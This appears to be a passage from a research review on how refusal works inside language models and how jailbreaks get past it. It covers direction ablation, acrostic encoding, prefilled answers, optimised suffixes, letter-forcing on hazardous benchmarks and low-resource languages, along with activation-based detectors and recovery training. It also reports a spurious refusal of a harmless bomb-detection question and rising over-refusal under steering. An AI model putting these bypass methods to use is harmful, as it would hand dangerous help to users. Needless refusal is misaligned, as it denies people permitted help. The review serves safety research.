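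h · r̂ = o₁ · r̂ + o₂ · r̂ + … + oₙ · r̂

They ablated the direction from the outputs of chosen components before those outputs joined the stream, rather than from the stream itself. They started with every component upstream of the point where ablation worked best, then repeatedly dropped from the set the one that seemed to matter least. They stopped when dropping another would have noticeably reduced the number of harmful answers.

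Between 28 and 48 per cent of the upstream components, or 10 to 13 whole attention or MLP layers per model, were enough to reproduce 88 to 101 per cent of the steering effect. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, while MLPs made smaller contributions in more places. In Qwen3 4B, two of the selected MLPs contributed in the opposite direction.

Siu and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is not diffusely encoded, but the components they selected supplied only 50 to 63 per cent of it, and the excluded components supplied the rest. Ablating the direction from the excluded components alone had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, with success rates of 1.6 and 3.3 per cent. It succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in Mistral Small and 34.6 per cent in Qwen3 4B.

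A threshold could explain why components that contribute a lot to refusal can seem not to matter when they are ablated. Suppose ten components each write one unit along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total is at least 5. Ablating six of them leaves 4 units, so the model answers. Ablating the other four leaves 6, so it still refuses. The six then seem to be the mechanism and the four seem irrelevant, although all ten contribute equally and ablating any six would have stopped the refusal.

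Real components are less interchangeable than this. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random during the search, a core of 8 to 12 components remained each time. But they claim only that steering their set is sufficient, not that the set is the smallest possible, and they studied only one direction per model.

Their second claim looks weaker. Steering with only the largest 51 to 54 per cent of the direction's entries preserved most of the effect, which they take as a sign that a limited set of entries carries refusal. But they chose enough entries to account for 95 per cent of the direction's squared length, and in a long vector with entries drawn at random from a bell curve, the largest 55 per cent would account for the same share. The refusal direction is therefore barely more concentrated than a random one.

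### Heads that detect and heads that refuse

Studying single attention heads might reveal a more specific division of labour than studying whole layers. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for such a division in six models, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model.

They defined three kinds of parts. *Detection heads* respond to the word that differs between two otherwise identical prompts, attending to it more when it is harmful than when it is neutral. *Refusal heads* write along a refusal direction while the model produces its reply. *Safety neurons* also write along that direction, but sit inside MLPs. Because MLPs work on one position at a time, these neurons can only respond to information that attention has already brought to that position.

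Ablating the detection heads reduced what the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. Ablating the safety neurons reduced it further, whereas ablating random heads or neurons made little difference. Both results would also make sense if the parts merely shared an earlier cause, so Chu and colleagues patched only the detection heads' output between the two prompts in each pair. The table gives the share of the normal difference in refusal-head activity that this accounted for:

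| Model | Neutral output copied into harmful run | Harmful output copied into neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 30% | 66% |
| Mistral | 35% | 71% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31% | 52% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 60% |
| Llama 3 | 1% | 18% |

In five models, detection heads influence refusal heads. But removing their signal when the model read a harmful request affected the refusal heads less than adding it when the model read a neutral one, as we would expect if other parts of the model also carry information about the harm. In Llama 3, nearly all of that information seems to travel by other routes. The experiment measured the activity of refusal heads, not whether the model refused.

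Chu and colleagues then strengthened the parts in Qwen3, which had replied safely to an automated jailbreak 53 per cent of the time. That rate rose to 91 per cent with stronger detection heads, 88 per cent with stronger refusal heads and 100 per cent with all three kinds of parts strengthened. But Llama 3 refused every plain harmful request until the researchers strengthened all three, which lowered its safety rate to 91 per cent.

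Over-refusal also rose in five of the six models on 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. The paper calls the changes marginal, which is hard to accept for Mistral, whose rate rose from 32 to 48 per cent. The way the researchers chose the detection heads may be part of the problem. The harmful and harmless versions in each pair differ by one word, so some of the heads could be responding to alarming words instead of harm, and the bleach request contains no alarming words.

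### Fifty neurons and a change of wording

The smallest count comes from Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, who ranked single neurons in the MLPs of several models. They scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers:

importance = c × Δa

Here *c* is how strongly the neuron's output favours opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure", and Δa is how much its activation changes when the researchers alter the harmful words in a request. A neuron scores highly only if both are large.

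Ablating the top 50 of 350,208 neurons in Qwen3 4B changed the form of the model's reply to 80 per cent of 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. The most common change was from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers barely affected the model's preference for refusing words. Copying the top 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones caused a refusal in all six cases tested.

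This looks a lot like Claude's public safety notice. In both models, researchers removed the standard refusal but left enough knowledge of harm for the model to produce a warning. The scoring method makes that outcome more likely in Qwen3, because *c* measures each neuron's direct effect on the first word of the reply. It therefore favours late neurons that determine how the reply opens, and can miss earlier ones that detect whether a request is harmful.

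Another result in the same paper fits less well with this. On the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, ablating them turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the researchers counted as compliance. They generated only 60 tokens for that test, and some of the replies may have been warnings that didn't open with a refusal. That would explain why the two counts differ, but it would also mean that "compliance" was a poor label.

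Liu and colleagues conclude that a thin layer of refusal wording covers much sturdier safety behaviour, part of which they call indestructible. Their evidence supports the thin layer but not the word "indestructible", because Siu and colleagues obtained harmful answers from the same model by ablating the refusal direction.

### One model, three answers

All three studies tested a version of Qwen3 4B, which makes it easier to see why their results differ:

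| Study | What the researchers changed | Result in Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | The refusal direction in the outputs of 11 of 39 upstream components | 91% of the steering effect |
| Chu and colleagues | The output of detection heads | 20% or 60% of the difference in refusal-head activity, depending on the direction of patching |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 of 350,208 MLP neurons | Mostly new wording, with 3 of 520 replies complying |

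Ablating the refusal direction from the outputs of eleven components removes whatever their many neurons and attention heads write along that direction. Ablating 50 neurons removes everything those neurons write, but all the other neurons and the heads can still write along the refusal direction. Ablating the direction can therefore stop refusals that ablating the neurons only rewords.

Gemma 2 9B is a more extreme case. Liu and colleagues found that ablating the neurons they ranked highest had no effect on its preference for refusal words. Yet when Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction in the same model, refusals nearly vanished for several kinds of unsafe request. Refusal in this model is therefore easy to control through a direction, but Liu and colleagues could not trace it to a few neurons with their method.

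## What changes inside a model when a jailbreak works?

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to advertise bleach mixed with ammonia because it recognised the danger, classed the request as harmful and then began an apology. A jailbreak can interrupt that sequence at several points. The harmful reply may look the same whichever step fails, but the model's activations should differ:

| Failure | Representation of harm | Refusal signal |
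|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the harm | Weak or absent | Weak, because nothing triggers it |
| The model recognises the harm without triggering refusal | Present | Weak, although nothing pushes it down |
| Something suppresses refusal | Present | Forms, then shrinks |
| The pull to continue outcompetes refusal | Present | Present, but weaker than the pull to continue |

Suppression and competition are especially easy to confuse. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that carries on with an answer, and gives them the scores r and c. The probability of refusing is

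p = eʳ / (eʳ + eᶜ)

With r = 4 and c = 2, the model refuses 88 per cent of the time. That drops to 5 per cent if a jailbreak suppresses refusal, lowering r to −1, or if it leaves r alone and raises c to 7. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to measure the refusal signal as well as the probability of refusing.

### Spelling a word without recognising it

Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak that partly works on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is a meaningless phrase whose initials spell "bomb", followed by a request to decode the word and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to give instructions, but at the end of the sentence it stopped and declined to go into detail.

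When a user asks the same thing openly, Haiku refuses at once. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for harmful requests and refusal. Haiku decoded the hidden word correctly, which might suggest that it had identified the request before it replied.

The attribution graph suggests that Haiku didn't represent the concept of a bomb before writing the word. For each word in the phrase, it identified the first letter and promoted tokens with that letter in the right place. These contributions combined only at the output, where they made "BOMB" the most likely word. Nothing earlier in the network combined them into the concept of a bomb, so nothing could activate the features for harmful requests. The model also had about a 10 per cent chance of misspelling the word, for instance by adding a letter, which would be odd if it had represented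 the concept first.

Once Haiku had written the word "bomb", the word was part of its input, but the model still didn't refuse. It repeated the wording of the request, mostly through copying and grammar. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model now represented both a bomb and a request for instructions but hadn't connected the two. The features for making a bomb became strongly active only after Haiku had written the whole phrase. They then reached about 80 per cent of the level they had when the request was made openly.

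To test this, the researchers activated one of the bomb-making features earlier, at the decoded word. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. When the researchers activated features that respond to bombs in general, the probability of refusal was at most 6 per cent at every strength they tested. This comparison is the best evidence that Haiku was missing the combination of "make" and "bomb", not merely the subject of bombs. However, they had to activate the bomb-making feature at ten times the level it reached later, so its normal level might not have been enough.

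Haiku therefore did not detect the harm at first, but that doesn't explain why it continued after writing the phrase. By then, its tendency to refuse was competing with its tendency to finish the sentence. It had about a 5 per cent chance of stopping to refuse at that point, and slightly later it did so in about 30 per cent of completions. Once it had named the first ingredient, nearly every plausible continuation finished the clause or sentence. Changing one word of the hidden phrase could make Haiku very likely to refuse before it named any ingredient.

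Haiku began its refusal with "However" at the start of the new sentence, where features for harmful requests combined with new-sentence features to promote that word. The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero. Haiku still refused when they froze the attention patterns, mostly without the "However", but it kept complying when they let attention change.

The new-sentence features therefore seem to enable refusal by changing where attention heads attend, and an attribution graph can't show such changes. Activating the feature for making a bomb restored refusal only when attention could change, so the graph can't fully show how that happened either. It also couldn't show why the heads had failed to connect "make" with "bomb".

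### A refusal for the wrong reason

The researchers had planned to compare this jailbreak with a weaker one that spells the word out letter by letter. They expected the weaker version to fall somewhere between the acrostic and the open request. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes what happened instead when they varied both the spelling and the question:

| How the prompt gives the word | How to make one | How to detect one |
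|---|---|---|
| Openly | Refuses | Gives safety advice |
| Letter by letter | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden in initials | Starts to comply, then refuses | Answers |

Haiku refused a harmless question about detecting bombs because of how the user had spelled one word. In the attribution graph for Haiku's refusal to explain how to make a bomb, when the user had spelled out the word "bomb", the researchers found no active features specific to making one. The features for "bomb" fed more or less directly into the features for harmful requests. This suggested that "make" contributed little to the refusal, and that Haiku would also refuse if "detect" replaced it.

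The refusal also misdescribed the question. The user had asked about detecting bombs, but Haiku declined to give advice about *creating* explosives. The researchers traced the word "creating" to the concept of a bomb together with features for refusing. When they suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead. Haiku had apparently started to refuse and then filled in a topic that it would normally refuse to discuss. The pull towards a coherent sentence, which had kept a harmful answer going in the acrostic, kept a mistaken refusal going here.

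The graph doesn't explain why Haiku started to refuse. One "bomb" feature promoted the harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the openly worded detection question, which Haiku answered. When the researchers traced further back, they mostly found the graph's unexplained correction terms. They speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks from safety training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting. Even so, the replies show that this refusal was poorly grounded, because it depended on the spelling and not on whether the user wanted to build a bomb or find one.

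### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for competition between individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used pairs of prompts with the same content arranged differently, so that the model usually refused one and was more likely to continue the other. They selected the heads that contributed most to this difference and set the output of each to zero. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

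In Llama 2, the jailbreak succeeded on 16 per cent of 520 harmful requests. Amplifying three safety heads reduced this to 4 per cent, and amplifying three continuation heads increased it to 64 per cent.

These opposite effects reveal less than they seem to about what a head does. If removing a head makes a jailbreak less successful, amplifying it will often make the jailbreak more successful, whatever the head's function. A "continuation head" might instead help the model follow instructions or understand the request. Researchers would need to test it on harmless text to show that it drives continuation in general. Deng and colleagues also generated only 32 tokens per reply, so their results mainly concern how replies begin.

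A stronger result comes from using both groups of heads to defend the model. For each new token, the researchers ran the model normally, with the safety heads amplified and with the continuation heads amplified. They then combined the three sets of scores:

z = z(normal) + α [z(safety) − z(continuation)]

On another set of 100 harmful requests, this reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 58 to 10 per cent in Llama 2 and from 68 to 7 per cent in Qwen2.5. Using random heads instead left it at 53 and 67 per cent. The selected heads therefore matter for this jailbreak, although their names overstate what the evidence shows about them.

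The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models, helping Llama 2 recognise harm and helping Qwen2.5 refuse. Deng and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' test, in which a model must answer agreeably to identify a request as harmful. Removing the safety heads in Llama 2 cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89 to 52 per cent. In Qwen2.5, removing them made no difference, but amplifying them cut the share from 97 to 45 per cent, presumably because they pushed the model towards a negative answer. The same jailbreak could therefore work by overwhelming recognition in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen2.5.

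### Answering with a letter

A model can also fail to refuse when nobody is trying to trick it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on open-ended versions of its questions. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they usually refused its open-ended version. They also answered those multiple-choice questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

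The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the four options. With the options alone, Llama still gave the usual first word of a refusal a probability of about 0.5 on questions that it mostly refused in open form. Adding the instruction reduced this to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without demanding a bare letter, left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

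To see when the two replies diverged, the researchers used a tuned lens, a tool trained to predict the next token from activations partway through the network. On open-ended questions, the probability of the refusal word rose gradually over many layers. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply within a few layers, while that of the refusal word stayed near zero. Llama's activations also aligned less with the refusal direction on multiple-choice questions. For questions it usually refused in open form, their cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions, it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

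So refusal barely formed in Llama when the model had to choose a letter. The paper argues that choosing the letter suppressed refusal, and tests this by ablating the ten heads that most directly promoted the answer letters. This lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal word's from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect.

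This experiment supports competition better than suppression. If the letters together have 99 times the weight of the refusal word, refusal has a probability of 1 per cent. If ablation then cuts the letters to 19 times its weight, refusal rises to 5 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed. The order of events also counts against the paper's explanation. The refusal direction was already weak before the layers in which the letter emerged, and the ablated heads come later still, so they can't have weakened that earlier signal at the same token.

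The instruction to give a letter must therefore have affected refusal earlier, through a mechanism that ablating the heads didn't test. The instruction may have suppressed refusal, or the model may have recognised the harm without this triggering a refusal. The researchers didn't compare how strongly the model represented harm in the two formats, so their results don't show which explanation is right. In Qwen3, the difference along the refusal direction was weak and ablating the heads didn't restore refusal. The effect on replies was similar in both models, but almost all the evidence about its cause comes from Llama.

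### Harmful requests in other languages

Translation changes the words of a request but largely preserves its meaning, so it is a good test of whether refusal depends on the request's harmfulness. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 385 harmful English requests. They translated both versions into 17 languages and grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text is available. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8 per cent of the harmful requests in the top tier, but more than 70 per cent in the two lowest tiers. Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, also tended to do worse in lower tiers.

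The researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the top three tiers, the probes scored at least 0.85 through most of the network, even for third-tier languages in which the models often complied with harmful requests. In those languages, the activations contained information about harm but didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and for two languages they approached chance in the later layers, which suggests the models often failed to represent the harm at all.

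The angles between directions could explain the weak link between harm and refusal. The representation of harm lay 40 to 65 degrees away from the English representation even in the top tier of languages, and almost 90 degrees away in the lowest. For example, a harm signal of 10 units contributes 5 units along a refusal direction 60 degrees away, but only 0.9 units along one 85 degrees away. The same amount of harm could cross the threshold for refusal in one language and fall far short in another.

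Ifebi and colleagues found no language in which a strong enough harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and something then suppressed it. Their evidence is correlational. Each harmful request differed from its harmless partner in a single phrase, so the probes may have detected alarming words rather than harm. The researchers also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the model had misunderstood the request and written something irrelevant. This is a particular concern in languages the model handles poorly.

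### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

If a model represents harm but doesn't refuse, a separate detector might still find the harm in its activations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for the best place to detect it. They copied activations from harmful requests (such as how to make a bomb) into harmless ones (such as how to make a cake) and checked when the model refused. Across 40 pairs, activations from just after the harmful word were the most effective at causing refusals, and those from the end of the prompt, where researchers usually take the refusal direction, were less effective.

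Some jailbreaks add text after a harmful request. A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the added text can't change the activations at the request itself, including any signal there that the request is harmful. It can still weaken refusal at the end of the prompt. Suppressed refusal therefore explains these attacks better than a failure to recognise harm. This argument doesn't apply to attacks that reword the request or put text before it.

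Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to scan activations across several layers and every token of a prompt for such signals. Its training data contained about 5,500 prompts, from which they had removed examples marked as jailbreaks. They then tested it on three kinds of attack: answers with a prefilled opening, meaningless suffixes found by optimisation, and fluent text that disguises the request. They set the alarm threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Each cell gives the detection rate of an ordinary linear probe, then that of the new detector:

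| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 97% / 99% | 68% / 99% | 87% / 99% |
| Optimised suffix | 83% / 88% | 71% / 97% | 64% / 85% |
| Fluent disguise | 99% / 99% | 32% / 99% | 99% / 100% |

These results are impressive for attacks that the detector was not trained on. They also fit the idea that the signal is concentrated at a few tokens. When the researchers averaged the detector's readings over the whole prompt instead of taking the strongest one, detection of fluent disguises in Llama fell from 100 per cent to zero. When they optimised suffixes to evade the detector, it still caught 84 per cent, and many of the prompts it missed had lost their harmful meaning.

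The false alarms could still be a problem. If ten of 10,000 requests were jailbreaks, a detector with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 1,000 harmless requests. The rate should be lower on ordinary traffic than on XSTest's deliberately tricky questions, but how much lower would have to be tested.

A detector can also pick up something other than harm. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), classifiers reliably separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using the activations of eight models. Three were base models with no safety training, so the jailbreaks probably had no trained refusal to suppress. The classifiers may instead have detected the style of the prompts, many of which included instructions to play a character or ignore the model's rules.

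Kadali and Papalexakis's results are also weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the jailbreaks in the training and test sets came from the same larger collection and included hardly any optimised ones. They also used the classifiers to intervene in a Llama model whose refusal behaviour had already been removed. Skipping the layers that looked most affected by a jailbreak stopped 78 of 100 attacks and left 94 of 100 harmless replies intact. But they counted garbled text as a stopped attack, so this doesn't show that skipping layers restored refusal.

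### Is there a common explanation?

In every successful jailbreak, refusal is weaker than the alternatives when the model chooses its words, but this nearly restates the fact that the jailbreak worked. More specific explanations don't cover every case. An optimised suffix leaves the harm signal at the request unchanged, whereas Haiku had no representation of a bomb to suppress when it began decoding the acrostic. Within one sentence of its reply, Haiku then went from not recognising the harm to a state where refusal competed with the alternatives.

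These differences affect which defences could work. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal should help in languages where the model represents harm but doesn't act on it, but would do little where the model barely represents the harm. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss encoded requests that the model can't decode. A detector that read only the prompt would probably also miss the acrostic, because Haiku connected "make" with "bomb" only after it had started to answer.

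## Does a refusal last beyond the first words of an answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped partway through a dangerous answer, although only when it reached a new sentence. Many models don't stop at all. If someone supplies the first few words of an answer that complies (prefilling), a model that would have refused will often carry on from there. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's reply. They call this shallow safety alignment, and in this report's terms it is a lack of persistence.

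### Measuring the change at each token

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which have had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from another model. At every position, both versions read the request and the answer so far, then predicted the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

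D = Σ p(chat) × ln [p(chat) / p(base)]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and D is zero if the two versions agree completely. The unit is the nat.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that continues. At the start of the reply, the chat model refuses with a probability of 95 per cent and the base model with 5 per cent:

0.95 ln (0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 ln (0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65 nats

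Further into the answer, the probabilities are 55 and 50 per cent:

0.55 ln (0.55 / 0.50) + 0.45 ln (0.45 / 0.50) = 0.005 nats

By this measure, training changed the first prediction about 500 times as much as the later one. In both real model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

A small divergence can still matter if it continues over many tokens. Raising the chance of a refusal from 0.1 to 1 per cent at every token produces a divergence of only 0.014 nats per token, but over 100 tokens it raises the chance of refusing at some point from about 10 to 63 per cent. A model may therefore still recover even if the divergence is small.

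Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of a harmful answer to test whether the model would recover. Llama 2 almost never gave harmful answers without prefilling. It did so for 42 per cent of requests after five prefilled tokens and 57 per cent after 40, so most of the increase came from the first five. Even after 40, the model avoided a harmful answer 43 per cent of the time, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening.

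They also tried the reverse, prefilling the base models' answers with refusals such as "I apologize". Without a prefill, the base models gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of requests (Llama) and 85 per cent (Gemma). Depending on which of five refusal openings was used, this fell to between 2 and 16 per cent for Llama and between 1 and 14 per cent for Gemma. Pretraining had apparently already taught the models that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those openings more likely.

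To remedy this, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, teaching it to recover after starting a harmful answer. Half the time, the example answer began with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. The rate of harmful answers after 40 prefilled tokens fell from 57 to 4.5 per cent, while the model's win rate on a general test of answer quality fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The training also made the model more resistant to optimised suffixes, which are added to the request rather than the answer. This makes sense because such suffixes are usually optimised to make the model begin its answer agreeably.

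The order of training examples may matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order with standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged order. Standard training therefore also suppressed later tokens, but less strongly.

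### Why the training signal might fade

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary training doesn't teach a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice in stopping partway.

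Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical explanation. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a language model's tendency to continue whatever kind of text it has begun. If training raises the probability p of a particular next token, the push on that token's score is

d ln p / dz = 1 − p

where z is the score. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5 per cent. The push is 0.95. A few words later, once the answer reads "I cannot help with", the model might give the expected next word 99 per cent, and the push is only 0.01. The example contains a whole refusal, but the model learns mostly from its opening.

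Under their theorem, the trained model's predictions after some position in an answer stay close to the base model's if three conditions hold. The base model must be almost certain of every next token after that position in the training answers, whether those answers are refusals or harmful. There must be limits on how sharply the model's scores and probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The learning rate must also be small enough that the weights can't move far in total.

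The first assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which they call a "soft" match to the theory. At 0.5, the push is still half its maximum. Much of that push may concern the choice between equally good wordings, and different examples would push that choice in different directions. The signal about whether to refuse could therefore be weaker than 0.5 suggests, but these measurements don't separate it from the signal about wording.

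Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Young considers training that scores the harmfulness of a model's whole reply. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is the average of

Cov(hₜ, ∇ ln P(yₜ))

where P(yₜ) is the probability of token yₜ given the text before it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The covariance is zero if every possible token at that position leads to the same expected harm. For example, suppose that every reply that opens with "Sorry" ends up harmless and every reply that opens with "Sure" ends up harmful. The first token then settles the matter, and later tokens receive no signal. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the harm horizon.

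This result depends on the model already failing to recover. If a model sometimes recovers partway through an answer, as Haiku did, its later tokens still affect the expected harm and training can reinforce the recovery. Later tokens also affect the expected harm if a detailed harmful answer scores worse than a vague one. Young also assumes a fixed and reliable measure of harm, and acknowledges that the theorem describes where training applies pressure, not where behaviour changes. The two accounts make shallow alignment unsurprising under ordinary training, but they don't prove it inevitable.

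Both accounts favour training on recoveries, and Lyu and colleagues argue that such training should cover the whole answer. They found that harmful text can redirect a model even when it appears well into a refusal. They then compared three ways of training Llama 2 further, using 100 tokens of harmful text for the test:

| Further training | Harmful answers, text at the start | Harmful answers, text inside a refusal |
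|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 84% | 86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 21% | 34% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside refusals | 21% | 6% |

Models trained to recover at the start of an answer were worse at recovering later, which suggests that they partly learned to recover at a particular position, not only in response to harmful text. However, this version of the training always used 50 tokens of harmful text, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length. The fixed length could have made what the models learned less general.

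### What happens inside a prefilled answer

None of this shows whether a model that continues a harmful answer still represents the request as harmful. Kwon (2026) investigated this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights from the Qwen, SmolLM and Phi families. A short agreeable opening to the answer cut refusals from nearly 100 per cent to 5 per cent or less in three of them, and from 63 per cent to zero in SmolLM2. The effect was somewhat weaker in larger models, with refusals falling to 24 per cent in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and to 15 per cent in a 14-billion-weight Phi model.

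Kwon trained probes for harm at the last token of the request. Prefilled words come after that token, so, like a suffix added after a request, they can't change what the probes detect. The probes do show that the four models had represented the harm in the requests they went on to answer, which scored 0.91 to 0.98 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were less clear for unfamiliar wording. For the smallest Qwen model, unsafe questions from XSTest averaged only 0.49, compared with 0.21 for harmless questions that sound dangerous.

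To see what could bring refusal back, Kwon intervened on that Qwen model while it continued the prefilled answer:

| Intervention | Refusals | Refusals in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests | 100% | 100%, using the average for harmless requests |
| Add a harmfulness direction | 48% | 14%, using random directions |
| Add the difference between the model's average activations when refusing and when complying | 74% | 0%, using a random direction |
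| Stop the early answer from attending to the prefilled words | 24% | 1%, removing as much attention elsewhere |

Any large disruption at that point seems to break the continuation, after which the model falls back on refusing. Without the first control, full replacement would have been mistaken for the best evidence that harm drives refusal. The harmfulness direction has a real but partial effect. When Kwon added it only during the answer, refusals of harmless requests rose to 12 per cent. Adding it to the request as well raised them to 40 per cent, so the direction couldn't restore refusal selectively when applied everywhere.

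Kwon credits the 74 per cent to using the model's full refusing state, where single directions had failed. But a difference between two averages is itself a single direction, obtained in much the same way as the usual refusal direction. The two averages also come from a model writing a refusal and one writing instructions, so the difference between them may largely represent the wording of an apology.

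Adding the harmfulness direction over the first half of the answer restored refusal about as often as adding it throughout (42 against 41 per cent). Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6 per cent of cases, even at double strength. But the answer was only 22 tokens long, including the prefilled words, so a late intervention left the model about ten tokens in which to refuse. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens hundreds of tokens into an answer.

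The attention experiment gives the best clue to why prefilling works. Kwon repeated it on the base version of the model, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Stopping the early answer from attending to the prefilled words cut harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while removing the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64. A 7-billion-weight base model behaved similarly. Prefilling therefore relies mostly on the ordinary tendency to continue a text, as autoregressive consistency predicts. This supports competition over suppression, two explanations that were hard to separate for other jailbreaks. Safety training mainly affects what the model does when the continuation breaks down. The chat model moved a larger share of the freed probability to refusal words than the base model (0.24 against 0.03).

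### Looking for the decision

Kwon also looked for a representation of the decision to refuse, separate from harm. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Since all 70 requests were harmful and had the same opening, the difference between the two groups should reflect the decision more than the harm.

The decision was hard to read from any single direction. Kwon measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. The difference between the two groups' averages scored 0.648, barely better than the harmfulness direction's 0.640. The best single direction from any layer and any of the first four positions scored 0.727, which is probably too high because Kwon picked the best of many. Adding the main decision direction to a fully prefilled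 answer didn't restore refusal beyond a few per cent.

A linear probe that could use the whole activation reached about 0.85, so Kwon concludes that the information is spread over several directions rather than weak. The exact figure is unreliable because there were only 70 examples and each activation has thousands of entries. The pattern held for other Qwen models but not for SmolLM2, where a single direction did as well as the full probe.

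Kwon searched for a compact refusal circuit and found none. Ablating each of the smallest Qwen model's 336 attention heads in turn never lowered the refusal rate. Faulty code would have given the same result, but Kwon confirmed that ablating a head or a whole attention layer changed the model's scores for the next token. Ablating all the attention layers stopped the refusals, but only because the model then wrote the same gibberish in reply to every prompt. In the 14-billion-weight Phi model, only one attention layer made much difference to refusals when ablated, and ablating it also made the text worse.

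These checks show that the interventions worked, but they don't rule out a compact circuit for refusal. Ablating heads one at a time misses heads that can compensate for each other, and Kwon didn't test individual MLP neurons or SAE features. Siu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues found parts that matter by intervening on groups. Kwon's failure to find a single direction that controls refusal doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, because they removed refusal from ordinary replies, while Kwon tried to restore it in prefilled ones.

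### Asking the model again, mid-answer

A model that has written hundreds of harmful tokens can still refuse if the assistant header, the marker tokens that open its turn, is inserted again. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the header partway through a harmful answer and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. Most models with good safety training then refused more than 95 per cent of the time, however long the harmful text was. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 prefilled tokens, but reinserting the header raised this to more than 95 per cent, even after 500 tokens.

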